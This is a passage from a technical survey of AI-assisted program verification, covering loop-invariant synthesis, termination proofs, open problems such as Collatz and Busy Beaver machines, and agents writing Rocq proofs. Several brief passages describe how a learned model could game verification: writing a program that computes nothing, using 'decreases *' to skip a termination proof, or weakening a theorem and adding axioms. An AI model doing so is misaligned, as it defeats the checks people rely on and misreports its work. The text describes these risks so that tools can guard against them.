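VerIbmc ran entirely on one local machine, which matters to companies that can't send their code to an outside provider. Small local models can also improve a great deal with training, and the verifier can label the training data. King and Koutavas took Dafny programs with correct invariants and broke the invariants, for example by changing ≤ to < or deleting a condition. They kept the broken versions that Dafny rejected and trained small models to restore the originals using Dafny's error messages. They also removed some invariants completely and trained the models to supply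 them. On 472 other programs, with no examples in the prompt, training raised the share that Gemma-4-E4B got verified from 8.1% to 50.8%, and the share for Qwen3.5-4B from 9.3% to 53.6%.

### Feedback on a single step of reasoning

A counterexample proves that a guessed invariant is wrong, but a learned model may not be able to identify which part of its reasoning failed. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a tool that prompts the model to justify its guess and then checks the justification step by step.

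In one example, a starts at 0, and each pass either adds 1 to it or subtracts 1, while a counter j runs from 1 to m. The program must end with a between −m and m. GPT-4o proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, that j ≥ 1, and that m > 0. All three pass the start and preservation checks but fail the exit check. The loop ends when j > m, but the invariants allow j to be much larger than m, so a could also exceed m.

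When the team told GPT-4o only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the first with −m ≤ a ≤ m. That fails preservation, because a could equal m and then increase. LORIS instead proceeds as follows:

1. It asks the learned model to prove the failed condition in numbered steps of ordinary English. In one step, GPT-4o went from j > m to j = m + 1.
2. A separate session translates each step into a formula, in this case "j > m implies j = m + 1".
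3. An SMT solver tests each formula. This one is invalid, since j could be m + 2.
4. LORIS quotes the faulty step back to the model, with the reason it fails. GPT-4o then added the missing bound, j ≤ m + 1, and the proof went through.

The translation in the second step is sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues read 108 translated steps and found 90 faithful to the English. A bad translation can give the model a misleading hint, but it can't lead to a false proof, because the verifier Frama-C still checks the final invariants against the program.

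In five runs on each of 460 single-loop C programs, LORIS with GPT-4.1 solved 445 programs at least once, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. Two earlier tools, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, which rely on counterexamples and on recombining parts of guesses, solved 414 and 409 with the same model and the same limits on time and text. On 50 further programs with non-linear properties, which involve products of variables, LORIS solved 47 with either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o4-mini.

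GPT-4.1 solved 140 of the 445 programs only after feedback, having failed at the first attempt in all five runs. Some of these successes may have come from the extra attempts alone, but the feedback probably helped, since five fresh starts had failed. LORIS used more text than the older tools, but a successful run with GPT-4.1 cost only about four cents.

Checking single steps doesn't help when the model has misunderstood the whole program. In one failure, a loop had a branch that changes y to −y, but only if y > 10·w and z ≥ 100·x. Since z always equals 10·w and y never exceeds 100·x, these conditions can't both hold, and the branch never runs. GPT-4.1 assumed that y could become negative and kept trying to repair its invariants for negative values. In another failure, the right invariant depended on the variable `flag`, which determines whether the loop follows one pattern or another. The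 model found both patterns and joined them with "or", but it never linked them to `flag`. When preservation failed, it weakened the invariant until it was too weak to prove the result.

### What learned models add to a strong solver

A correct invariant is useful only if it improves the solver's performance. Wei and colleagues measured this with UAutomizer (Ultimate Automizer), a leading solver that finds its own invariants. Their benchmark has 866 programs with loops from SV-COMP, an annual verification competition.

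The Quokka system runs two UAutomizer checks in parallel. One checks whether the proposed statement is always true at a given point in the program, and the other checks whether the program's final claim follows if we assume the statement. Quokka accepts the proof only if both checks succeed. In one example, the claim is that x never equals 700 at the end. The guess x > 0 is true but doesn't help. The guess that x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 is enough to prove the claim, since 700 is a multiple of 7. UAutomizer may use other invariants of its own in the first check, so a guess can help without being inductive by itself.

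The first version of the study, called InvBench (September 2025), found that verifiers based on learned models had no significant advantage over UAutomizer. The 2026 version, which tests nine learned models, reports that Quokka outperforms all earlier verifiers of this kind. The table shows how many programs each system solved that UAutomizer could not solve in the same time. Quokka and LEMUR, an older system that repairs its guesses by backtracking, both used GPT-5.2. Quokka used the best of eight guesses.

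| Time limit | Extra programs, Quokka | Extra programs, LEMUR |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 41 | 15 |
| 60 seconds | 25 | 13 |
| 250 seconds | 7 | 7 |
| 350 seconds | 4 | 4 |
| 500 seconds | 3 | 2 |

The two versions of the study therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. The learned model makes a clear difference when each program gets half a minute, but with eight minutes UAutomizer finds nearly everything on its own, and the model adds 3 programs out of 866. Part of Quokka's speed also comes from extra computing, since it runs up to 16 solver queries at once to test eight guesses.

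For some programs, the help lasts longer. UAutomizer solved none of a separate set of hard problems within ten minutes, while Quokka solved 24 of them in 250 seconds or less, compared with 18 for LEMUR. GPT-5.2 is also about a year old, and newer models generally did better in the study. A single guess from GPT-5.2 was correct for 710 of the 866 programs, against 487 for Claude Opus 4.1.

Wei and colleagues argue that elaborate methods for repairing guesses become less necessary as learned models improve. The other two studies support this. VerIbmc's symbolic steps helped its strongest model solve only three more problems. When Li and colleagues combined LORIS with a method that collects the valid parts of failed guesses, GPT-4.1's success rate rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%.

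### Interacting loops and linked data

Most of these test programs have a single loop over a few whole numbers. With two loops, an error in one can show up in the other. The first loop below comes from another program that Loopy solved and Ultimate did not, and the second undoes its work:

```
x := n;  y := 0;
while x > 0 do  x := x − 1;  y := y + 1;
while y > 0 do  y := y − 1;  x := x + 1
```

If n is a natural number, the program ends with x = n, and both loops have the invariant x + y = n, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. Suppose a learned model omits x + y = n from the first loop's invariant but includes it in the second's. Every check on the first loop passes, but verification fails at the start of the second, because the verifier has established only that x = 0 and y ≥ 0. The error message points to the second loop, even though its invariant is correct, and Houdini would delete x + y = n from it.

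One remedy is to put each loop in a separate method. Dafny verifies a method using only the specifications of the methods it calls, so changing an invariant in one method can't break the proof of another. But a person or a learned model then has to write a specification for each method.

Data linked by pointers requires more complicated invariants. A linked list is a chain of memory cells, each of which holds a value and the address of the next cell. A program can reverse such a list by repeatedly moving its first cell to the front of a new list. The invariant must state that the new list, read backwards and followed by what remains of the old one, gives the original list. It must also state that the two lists share no cells, because changing the link in a shared cell would change both lists. Ordinary first-order formulas can't define "reachable by following any number of links", so the verifier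 needs recursive definitions or special axioms, and solvers fail more often on those.

VerIbmc's results give some idea of the difference in difficulty. On four collections made up mainly of single loops over integers, its best combination solved 346 of 366 problems, or about 95%. On a fifth collection, which also includes arrays, pointers, function calls and nested loops, it solved 85 of 154, or about 55%. Integer overflow makes 21 of the 520 problems impossible to prove, but even if all 21 were in the fifth collection, excluding them would raise the success rate there only to 64%. VerIbmc does not handle heap-allocated structures such as linked lists.

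### Equations that need no guessing

For some loops, an algorithm can compute the invariant directly. *Algebraic and Algorithmic Methods for Computing Polynomial Loop Invariants* (2024) describes a common approach, which is to write each variable as a formula in the number of passes and then eliminate that number. After n passes of the division program, q = n and r = a − n·b. Replacing n with q gives r = a − q·b, which is the equation in the invariant.

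In 1976 Michael Karr gave an algorithm that finds all the linear equations between variables in an affine program. Assignments in such a program can only add up constants and constant multiples of variables, and branches ignore their tests, so either branch may run. *Polynomial Invariants for Affine Programs* (Hrushovski, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2018) extended this to all polynomial equations of any degree. The division program is affine if we ignore its loop test, and every polynomial equation between its variables follows from a = q·b + r. But the algorithm can't find r ≥ 0, because that is an inequality and depends on the test.

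In one of their examples, such an equation helps prove that a loop never ends. The program starts with x = 3 and y = 2. While 2y − x ≥ −2, each pass replaces x with 10x − 8y and y with 6x − 4y, using the old values in both formulas. The values of (x, y) are (3, 2), (14, 10), (60, 44) and so on. The algorithm finds an equation that simplifies to x − y = (3x − 4y)². If we write t for 3x − 4y, then 2y − x = 2t² − t, which is never less than −1/8, so the test always succeeds and the loop never ends.

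Small extensions of the language make such results impossible. Hrushovski and colleagues cite a proof by Müller-Olm and Seidl that no algorithm can always tell whether a given linear equation holds in affine programs that can also test whether two quantities are equal. Müllner, Moosbrugger and Kovács report in *Strong Invariants Are Hard* (2023) that no algorithm can compute the strongest polynomial invariant for programs that have branches and can multiply variables in assignments.

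Müllner and colleagues studied the case in between, a loop with such assignments but no branches. They proved that finding its strongest polynomial invariant is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, which had then been open for almost a century. The Skolem problem is to decide whether a sequence ever reaches 0 if each term is a fixed linear combination of the terms before it, as in the Fibonacci sequence. From such a sequence, they built a loop that reaches a particular state exactly when the sequence reaches 0. They then added a variable that becomes 0 in that state and stays 0, so the strongest invariant can be used to determine whether the sequence ever reaches 0.

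A proof of correctness usually needs only an invariant strong enough to imply the postcondition, which is often far easier to find than the strongest invariant.

### A loop with no decidable invariant

For some loops, every invariant that proves the postcondition is too complex for any algorithm to evaluate. *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants* (Blass and Gurevich, 2001) describes such a loop over three natural numbers, x, y and z, which all start at 0. Its only arithmetic is adding 1, doubling, and halving (rounding down). The loop never ends, so it satisfies the postcondition "false". But every invariant that proves this is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every choice of x, y and z, whether the invariant holds.

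The proof relies on two sets that no algorithm can separate. For example, among programs that return 0 or 1 if they stop, let A contain those that return 0 when run on their own text, and B those that return 1. Suppose an algorithm accepted everything in A and rejected everything in B. We could then write a program that runs this algorithm on its input and returns 1 if the algorithm accepts and 0 if it rejects. If the algorithm accepts this program's own text, the program returns 1 and belongs to B, so the algorithm should have rejected it. If the algorithm rejects the text, the program returns 0 and belongs to A, so it should have accepted it. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such algorithm can exist.

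Blass and Gurevich start from another inseparable pair, the sentences that the usual axioms of arithmetic prove and those that they refute. They encode sentences as states of a loop. From its starting state, the loop passes through every provable sentence and never reaches a refutable one. If it were started from a refutable sentence, it would eventually stop. The start and preservation conditions require an adequate invariant to be true of every provable sentence. The invariant must also be false of every refutable sentence, because otherwise preservation would make it true in a state where the loop stops, which the postcondition "false" rules out. An algorithm that evaluated the invariant would therefore separate the two sets.

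The loop does have an invariant, namely that the current state is one the program reaches from its start. As in Cook's theorem, arithmetic with multiplication can express this as a formula. The formula is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can evaluate it in every state, but it can still be proved to satisfy the three conditions, and Blass and Gurevich did prove that their loop never ends. A learned model could write the same proof in Lean. A computer can always evaluate a C condition, so a tool that accepts only C conditions as invariants, as VerIbmc does, could not prove this program correct however good its learned model became.

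### The cost of searching

Restricting the form of the invariant can make the search decidable. Given a finite set of candidate invariants, Houdini determines whether any conjunction of them proves the program correct, as long as the solver answers every query. Padon and colleagues showed in 2016 that the question is still decidable for some infinite families of invariants, including some for programs that use linked lists. A negative answer shows only that the family contains no suitable invariant, and the program may still be correct.

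Even a decidable search may take too long. Feldman, Immerman, Sagiv and Shoham proved in 2020 that for some families of systems with short invariants, any method that learns about the system only from a solver's answers needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the system's size. This holds even if the method has unlimited computing power for choosing its queries. They also found cases in which testing whole candidate invariants takes exponentially more queries than asking about the effects of individual steps.

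The exponential bound doesn't apply to a learned model that reads the code, a human reader, or any symbolic tool that analyses the program's text, because they all have information besides the solver's answers. The theorem explains why reading the code can help so much, but it doesn't guarantee that any reader will find the invariant quickly.

Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary programs need an undecidable invariant or an exponential search. Strictly speaking, Blass and Gurevich's theorem doesn't apply to a program with a fixed amount of memory, because such a program has finitely many states and an algorithm could in principle list the reachable ones.

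Most of the failures that researchers have examined have simpler causes. Wei and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen guesses on which the solver had run out of time, all from their three best learned models. Twenty-three repeated the program's final claim exactly or almost exactly, so they gave the solver nothing new. Nine were trivial, such as a simple bound on a variable, and seven were false. Six were correct, but the program's claim was wrong. Only five were strong, useful invariants that the solver could not handle in time.

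## Proving that a program terminates

A loop invariant can be correct even if the loop never ends. As shown earlier, the division program's proof of partial correctness remains valid if the precondition allows b = 0, although the program runs forever in that case. A verifier that checks only partial correctness would also accept `while true do nothing` for any postcondition. If training rewarded a learned model only for passing this check, the model could earn the reward by writing a program that computes nothing.

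### What a ranking function has to do

In its simplest form, a ranking function is a whole number that is at least 0 whenever a pass through the loop begins and decreases on every pass. Fractions would need a stricter rule, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on decreases forever without reaching 0.

A solver can check both conditions on a single pass through the loop. If the division program's precondition allows b = 0, the function r fails the check, and the solver can return b = 0 as a counterexample.

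A ranking function also gives an upper limit on the number of passes. Here r starts at a and falls by at least 1 on each pass, so there are at most a passes. The loop may still take too long to be practical. With a = 10¹⁸ and b = 1, a computer that completes a billion passes per second would need about 32 years.

The numbers in the proof must behave like those in the program. For the loop `while i ≤ n do i := i + 1`, the function n + 1 − i works if i can grow without limit. But if i is an 8-bit number and n is 255, adding 1 to 255 gives 0, and the loop never ends.

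In Dafny, the user writes the ranking function after the word `decreases`, though Dafny guesses simple ones itself. Dafny also accepts `decreases *`, which allows a loop to run forever. A learned model could use this to skip a termination proof it had failed to find, so a tool that requires total correctness has to reject `decreases *`.

Proof assistants also need termination to avoid proving false statements. If Lean accepted f(n) = f(n) + 1 as the definition of an ordinary function on numbers, subtracting f(n) from both sides would prove 0 = 1. Paulson (2026) explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle avoids this problem by building each recursive function from a well-founded relation (one with no infinite descending chain). Isabelle then proves that the function exists.

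### Pairs and ordinals

In some loops, no single variable falls on every pass. In this one, x and y are natural numbers:

```
while x > 0 do
    if y > 0 then y := y − 1
    else x := x − 1;  y := 9
```

The variables behave like the tens and units of a countdown. We can rank the states by the pair (x, y), comparing x first and y only if the x values are equal. This is called lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way. The single number 10·x + y would also work.

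If the program sets y to a number the user types in, instead of 9, the loop still always ends, but no ranking function with whole-number values exists. Such a function would have some value k at x = 2 and y = 0, so the loop could make at most k passes from there. But the user can type a number larger than k. The pair (x, y) still works, because x falls whenever y rises.

Ordinals extend the natural numbers so that a single value can represent a pair. The first ordinal after all the natural numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω² and ω^ω. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. For example, any step down from ω lands on a natural number, and only finitely many steps can follow, however large that number is. The pair (x, y) corresponds to the ordinal ω·x + y.

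Some loops need more than pairs, or lists of any fixed length. This one starts with a bag of natural numbers:

```
while the bag is not empty do
    remove a number n from the bag
    if n > 0 then add as many copies of n − 1 as the user asks for
```

A bag's rank is the sum of ω^n for each number n in it, added largest first. If the user swaps a 2 for a thousand 1s, ω² becomes ω·1000, which is smaller. The loop therefore always ends, although the bag may grow enormously on the way. Pairs cover only the ordinals below ω² and triples those below ω³, so no fixed length is enough for every starting bag, since a bag can start with any number in it.

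### When an algorithm can find the ranking function

For simple loops, finding a ranking function takes no guesswork. In 2004 Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko gave a method for loops that have a single path and whose test and assignments can be written as linear inequalities. If the variables range over the rational numbers and a linear ranking function exists, the method finds one.

In the division loop, for example, each pass satisfies r ≥ b, b ≥ 1 and r′ = r − b, where r′ is the value of r after the pass. Adding the two inequalities gives r ≥ 1, so r cannot be negative when a pass begins. Combining b ≥ 1 with the equation gives r′ ≤ r − 1, so r falls with each pass. The method searches for a linear expression together with the multiples of the loop's inequalities that prove both facts. By Farkas' lemma, every linear consequence of such inequalities can be derived by adding multiples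 of them. The search is therefore a linear programming problem, which fast algorithms can solve. If the variables can only be whole numbers, the method may miss a ranking function. Amir Ben-Amram and Samir Genaim later showed that deciding whether one exists in that case is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast algorithm that always works.

A loop can also end without having a linear ranking function:

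```
while x > 0 do  x := x + y;  y := y − 1
```

From x = 5 and y = 2, x takes the values 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2. It rises until y drops below 0 and then falls. No fixed combination of x and y falls on every pass while staying above a limit, but a lexicographic pair works, with max(y + 1, 0) first and x second.

In 2004, Podelski and Rybalchenko also introduced transition invariants, which let a prover combine several simple ranking arguments without putting them in order. A transition invariant is a statement about any two states of a run that are one or more passes apart. In the loop where the user types in y, for example, either x or y is always lower in the later state.

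A program terminates if, between any two states of every run, at least one of two natural-number variables, x and y, has fallen. If a run went on forever, we could label each pair of its states "x fell" or "y fell". By Ramsey's theorem, there would be an infinite subsequence of states in which every pair has the same label. One variable would then fall forever along that subsequence, which is impossible for a natural number. The same argument works for any finite number of labels.

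A transition invariant must cover any number of passes through the loop. Suppose a loop alternates between adding 1 to x while subtracting 1 from y, and doing the reverse. Each pass lowers one of the two variables, but after two passes both are back where they started. A solver checks a transition invariant by testing whether it holds after one pass, and whether it still holds when one more pass follows. As with loop invariants, the statement may need strengthening before it passes this test. For a different loop, in which each pass lowers x or y and x never rises, the statement that x or y has fallen passes once we add that x has not risen. Byron Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko used this method in Terminator, a Microsoft tool that checked Windows device drivers.

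### Learning a ranking function from runs

*Neural Termination Analysis* (2021), by Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert, trains a neural network to be the ranking function. The method runs the program on sample inputs and records its states. Training then penalizes the network whenever its output does not decrease from one recorded state to the next. The network's design keeps its output above a fixed limit. Finally, an SMT solver checks whether the output decreases in every execution, since the samples cover only some of them.

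This last step matters because many functions fit the samples. If the division program's sample runs all have quotients below 20, the function "20 − q, or 0 if that is negative" decreases on every recorded pass. But when the program divides 100 by 1, the function reaches 0 after 20 passes and stays there. A solver would find this failure at q = 20, but more runs with small quotients would never reveal it.

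*Neural Model Checking* (2024) extends the idea to systems that are supposed to run forever, and uses the solver's counterexamples to retrain the network. Suppose a circuit must eventually answer every request. A ranking function that decreases at every step while a request is waiting shows that no request waits forever. The trained network must meet this condition on every sample, because any sample where it fails is already a counterexample.

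A large language model can instead write the ranking function as a formula, such as r or the pair (x, y). A formula is usually much easier for a solver to check than a network. Sultan and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kamath and colleagues that uses large language models this way.

### Predicting without a ranking function

Sultan and colleagues studied whether learned models can predict if a program stops. GPT-5 made few mistakes on programs from the SV-COMP competition, but it gave a valid witness, a graph showing an endless run, for fewer than half of the programs it correctly identified as running forever.

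The competition's scoring makes wrong answers expensive:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says the program terminates | 2 |
| Correctly says it can run forever, with a valid witness | 1 |
| Correctly says it can run forever, without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrongly says it can run forever | −16 |
| Wrongly says it terminates | −32 |

Guessing that a program terminates raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 32 times out of 34, or about 94% of the time. To avoid wrong guesses, the team drew ten predictions for each program and counted the answer as "unknown" if they disagreed. GPT-5 then scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third, behind the winning tool PROTON and ahead of UAutomizer. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, scored 225 with single predictions and 2,895 with this method, but its answer was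 "unknown" for 23% of the programs.

Scores fell as programs got longer. GPT-5 made most of its errors on programs with several threads and almost none on loops, arrays and recursion. Memorization probably doesn't explain the results, since renaming the functions and variables made no difference.

A "terminates" answer earns its two points without any proof, so second place does not mean that GPT-5 was nearly as good as PROTON at proving termination. PROTON itself sometimes relies on what Sultan and colleagues call "high-confidence termination checks".

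When asked for a condition describing the inputs on which a program runs forever, rather than for a graph, Claude did less well if the condition was non-linear. Its first attempt was right 77% of the time on 40 programs with products or squares, compared with 87% on the simpler programs described earlier. Often its condition was correct but left out some of the inputs.

### Collatz and other open problems

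Some very short programs are hard for everyone. Nobody knows whether this one stops for every positive whole number n:

```
while n > 1 do
    if n is even then n := n / 2
    else n := 3·n + 1
```

The Collatz loop halves a number if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. Starting from 7, it climbs as high as 52 and reaches 1 after 16 passes. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop reaches 1 from every positive integer. Paulson notes that extensive testing has found no counterexample, and that a disproof Lean accepted in July 2026 turned out to exploit a bug in Lean's kernel. If the conjecture is true, the number of remaining passes is a ranking function, but proving that this number always exists is equivalent to proving the conjecture.

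*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conjecture was still open in October 2026. On 1 December, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested on Mastodon that it was perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is easy to explain.

In September 2026, Lech Mazur released a Lean-checked proof on ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics. It shows that at least a fixed fraction of the starting numbers n below any sufficiently large limit reach 1 within 10.46·ln(n) steps. The program meets this bound for n = 7, where it takes 16 steps and the bound allows 20, but not for n = 27, where it takes 111 and the bound allows 34. The theorem doesn't prove that the loop always terminates, because that requires every starting number to reach 1.

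John Conway proved in 1972 that no single algorithm can decide, across a general class of loops like this one, whether a given starting number ever reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture itself may still be provable.

Similar loops occur in tiny Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Researchers have proved in Rocq whether each machine with up to five states (internal settings) and two symbols stops when started on a blank tape. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate most of the proof into Lean. Lean proofs for the last two machines followed within two weeks.

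With six states there are still machines that nobody can settle. Dos Santos and colleagues describe one called Antihydra, which does the same as this loop:

```
x := 0;  y := 4
while y is even or x > 0 do
    if y is even then x := x + 2;  y := 3·y/2 + 2
    else x := x − 1;  y := 3·(y − 1)/2 + 3
```

Antihydra stops only if, at some point, y has been odd more than twice as often as it has been even. If odd and even values come up about equally often, x gains an average of 1/2 per pass and moves further from 0. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* calls such a machine "probviously non-halting", a blend of "probably" and "obviously". A learned model could reasonably predict that Antihydra runs forever, but nobody has proved it.

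AI systems are now settling some of the open machines and explaining why others are hard. Dos Santos and colleagues built a system around Google's Gemini that runs a machine, looks for patterns on its tape, guesses arithmetic rules that summarize many steps, and proves the rules in Lean. For eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before, it proved that each machine stops exactly when a Collatz-like loop does. Whether they stop is still an open question, but it is now far easier to study. More six-state machines than usual were settled in September 2026, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of the increase to AI solvers.

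### The Riemann machine

An open problem can stay open for more than a century and then fall. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the points where a certain function equals zero, but it can also be stated as a claim about whole numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H(n) be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the hypothesis is true exactly when this program never stops:

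```
n := 2
while σ(n) < H(n) + e^H(n) · ln H(n) do  n := n + 1
```

For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3, so the loop continues. If the hypothesis were false, the program would eventually reach a number for which the rule fails.

*The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, by Aaronson, describes a Turing machine that Adam Yedidia built in 2016. It has 5,372 states and stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. By October 2026 Google DeepMind had such a machine with 95 states. Nobody knew whether either machine would stop.

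These machines will never halt. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that it is correct and proves the right statement. The proof settled whether all these machines halt, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had done for a machine that James Randels described in 1965.

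The claim that no verifier can prove that this program stops may therefore be true only temporarily. A failed search in October 2026 was weak evidence about what a better search could find a month later.

### Goodstein's program

Other termination proofs are well known but need stronger axioms than some systems provide. Reuben Goodstein described an example in 1944. His procedure starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents also in base 2, so that 4 becomes 2² and 16 becomes 2^(2²). It then replaces every copy of the base with the next whole number, subtracts 1, and repeats these two steps until the number is 0.

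Starting from 3, the program runs as follows.

| Base | Number written in that base | Value | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from 4, the values begin 4, 26, 41, 60 and 83, and the program does eventually reach 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits. The last column of the table shows the ranking function, which replaces every copy of the base with ω. Changing the base does not affect the resulting ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. In the first step, the ordinal falls from ω^ω to ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, although the value rises from 4 to 26.

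These ordinals go up through ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, but stay below a limit called ε₀. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers, cannot prove that every descending sequence below ε₀ is finite. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it also cannot prove that Goodstein's program stops for every starting number. Peano arithmetic can prove that the program stops for any single starting number, because a complete run is a proof, even if it is far too long to write out.

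The general claim is easy to prove in ordinary set theory, Lean and Isabelle. ACL2, a prover used on processor designs, has the ordinals below ε₀ built in. A learned model that proposed the right ordinals would therefore succeed with these tools but fail with one restricted to Peano arithmetic.

### A machine that set theory cannot settle

A stronger system can settle whether more programs terminate, but not all of them. ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, is enough for nearly all of mathematics. We can write a program that searches through all the proofs in ZF and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the program runs forever. But a proof in ZF that it runs forever would also prove that ZF is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. ZF also cannot prove that the program stops, unless it proves something false.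 The same is true if we add the axiom of choice.

Yedidia and Aaronson published the first explicit Turing machine of this kind in 2016. It had 7,910 states and tested a related statement by Harvey Friedman. Friedman's proof that set theory can't settle the statement was never published. Later machines search directly for a contradiction in set theory. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record for fewest states fell from 335 to 215 in ten days in October 2026. ChatGPT helped find two of the machines along the way, and Vladimir Reshetnikov used Claude to formalize the result for the 215-state machine.

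Learned models can make the machine smaller, but proving that it runs forever requires a new axiom, such as the consistency of ZF, and no checker can verify that the axiom is true.

The table gives the smallest known machine for several of these questions. The weak Collatz conjecture is that 4, 2, 1 is the only cycle, so a machine can test it by searching for another cycle.

| The machine stops only if | States | Does it stop? |
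|---|---|---|
| Antihydra's x and y meet the stopping condition | 6 | Unknown, but almost certainly not |
| The weak Collatz conjecture is false | 14 | Unknown |
| Fermat's Last Theorem is false | 90 | No, proved in 1994 |
| The Riemann hypothesis is false | 95 | No, proved in 2026 |
| ZF contains a contradiction | 215 | Not if ZF is consistent, but ZF cannot prove this |

The smallest Turing machine for which ZF cannot settle whether it halts has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that it has at most 20. Antihydra could be such a machine, or there could be an ordinary proof of whether it halts that nobody has found yet.

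### Bounds, fuel and timeouts

Software engineers rarely need to wait to find out whether a program terminates, because they can change it so that it certainly does. They can do this in several ways, each with a different tradeoff.

The simplest way to make termination provable is to put a fixed bound on every loop. Gerard Holzmann's coding rules for safety-critical software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory require such a bound, and require that a tool be able to confirm it. The Linux kernel applies a similar restriction to eBPF programs, the small programs that users may load into it. It rejects any program that it cannot confirm will end within a set number of instructions, including some that would have ended safely.

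Fuel is a counter that a program uses up as it runs:

```
q := 0;  r := a;  fuel := N
while r ≥ b and fuel > 0 do
    r := r − b;  q := q + 1;  fuel := fuel − 1
if r < b then return q, r  else report "out of fuel"
```

This program stops even when b = 0, and its ranking function is `fuel`. The same change makes the Collatz loop stop. But the guarantee is weaker, because the program may now report failure instead of returning an answer. To restore the full guarantee, we have to prove that N is large enough. For division with b ≥ 1, the original ranking function r shows that N = a is always enough. For Collatz, nobody knows how to calculate a large enough N from the starting number without running the loop.

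The blockchain Ethereum runs programs written by strangers on fuel called gas. Every operation uses gas, which the sender pays for. If the gas runs out, Ethereum undoes the program's changes but does not refund the fee. A learned model can estimate how much gas a run will need. If the estimate is too low, the sender loses the fee, but the program still stops.

A timeout stops a program from outside after a set amount of real time, so nobody has to change the code. But the result depends on the speed of the computer and what else it is doing, so the same input may finish on one run and time out on another. With fuel, the same input always gives the same result. A timeout can also interrupt a program halfway through writing a file or while it holds a lock that other programs are waiting for. Proving that such an interruption does no harm is a separate task, which requires a formal model of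 what happens when the program stops at any point.

Servers and flight controllers should keep running, so engineers apply these limits to each request or control cycle, not to the whole program. Somebody has to choose the limit and decide what the system does when it is reached. A web server can return an error and move on to the next request, but a flight controller that runs out of time still has to send some command to the aircraft.

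## Proving whole programs with AI agents

A proof about a single loop may need only one invariant and one ranking function, but a proof about a whole program may need thousands of intermediate results that all fit together. In 2026 several teams gave this work to AI agents, which are learned models that can read files, run programs and act on the results over many steps.

### How an agent writes a proof

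Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN*, describe an agent for the proof assistant Rocq. It starts with a project in which one theorem has no proof, and repeats four steps:

1. Search the project for definitions and lemmas that might help.
2. Write or edit the whole proof.
3. Run Rocq on it.
4. Use the errors to decide whether to search again, repair a line or try a different plan.

The preservation condition of the division program shows how this can go. Rocq would display something like this:

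```
H : a = q * b + r
goal: (q + 1) * b + (r - b) = a
```

A Rocq proof is a list of commands, called tactics, that transform the goal until nothing remains to prove. Suppose H is the equation a = q * b + r, and the agent writes `rewrite <- H` to replace q * b + r in the goal with a. The goal doesn't contain exactly that expression, so Rocq reports that it found no match.

Because this message alone doesn't show what went wrong, RAIN runs Rocq again with a query just before the failing line and adds the goal and the hypothesis H to the message. The agent can then see that it should rewrite in the other direction. `rewrite H` replaces a with q * b + r, and the tactic `ring`, which does ordinary algebra, finishes the proof.

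Rocq also stops at the first error, even if more than one of the proof's separate cases is wrong. RAIN temporarily skips the failing case so that Rocq can check the others, and shows the agent up to three errors at once. If the errors look alike, the agent may have divided the proof into the wrong cases.

When the agent claims to have finished, RAIN checks that Rocq accepts the project, that the theorem's statement hasn't changed, and that the agent has neither added axioms nor used commands that skip a proof. Without these checks, the agent could succeed by proving an easier theorem.

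RAIN, using the learned model DeepSeek-v4-flash, proved 91 of 100 theorems from open-source projects in one attempt each. PALM, an older system, proved 61 of the 93 it could run on, with 40 attempts at each. But ordinary coding agents do about as well as RAIN. Using GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 94.7% of its attempts and RAIN in 92.7%. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from the learned model, and RAIN's main benefit is a lower cost. Memorized proofs probably don't explain the results, because RAIN succeeded in 93.3% of its attempts on a project that appeared after DeepSeek-v4-flash.

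Long proofs were much harder for RAIN. Its success rate was 95.7% on theorems that people had proved in at most 30 steps and 51.8% on theorems that took them more, although only 11 of the 100 theorems were in the second group.

### The vericoding benchmark

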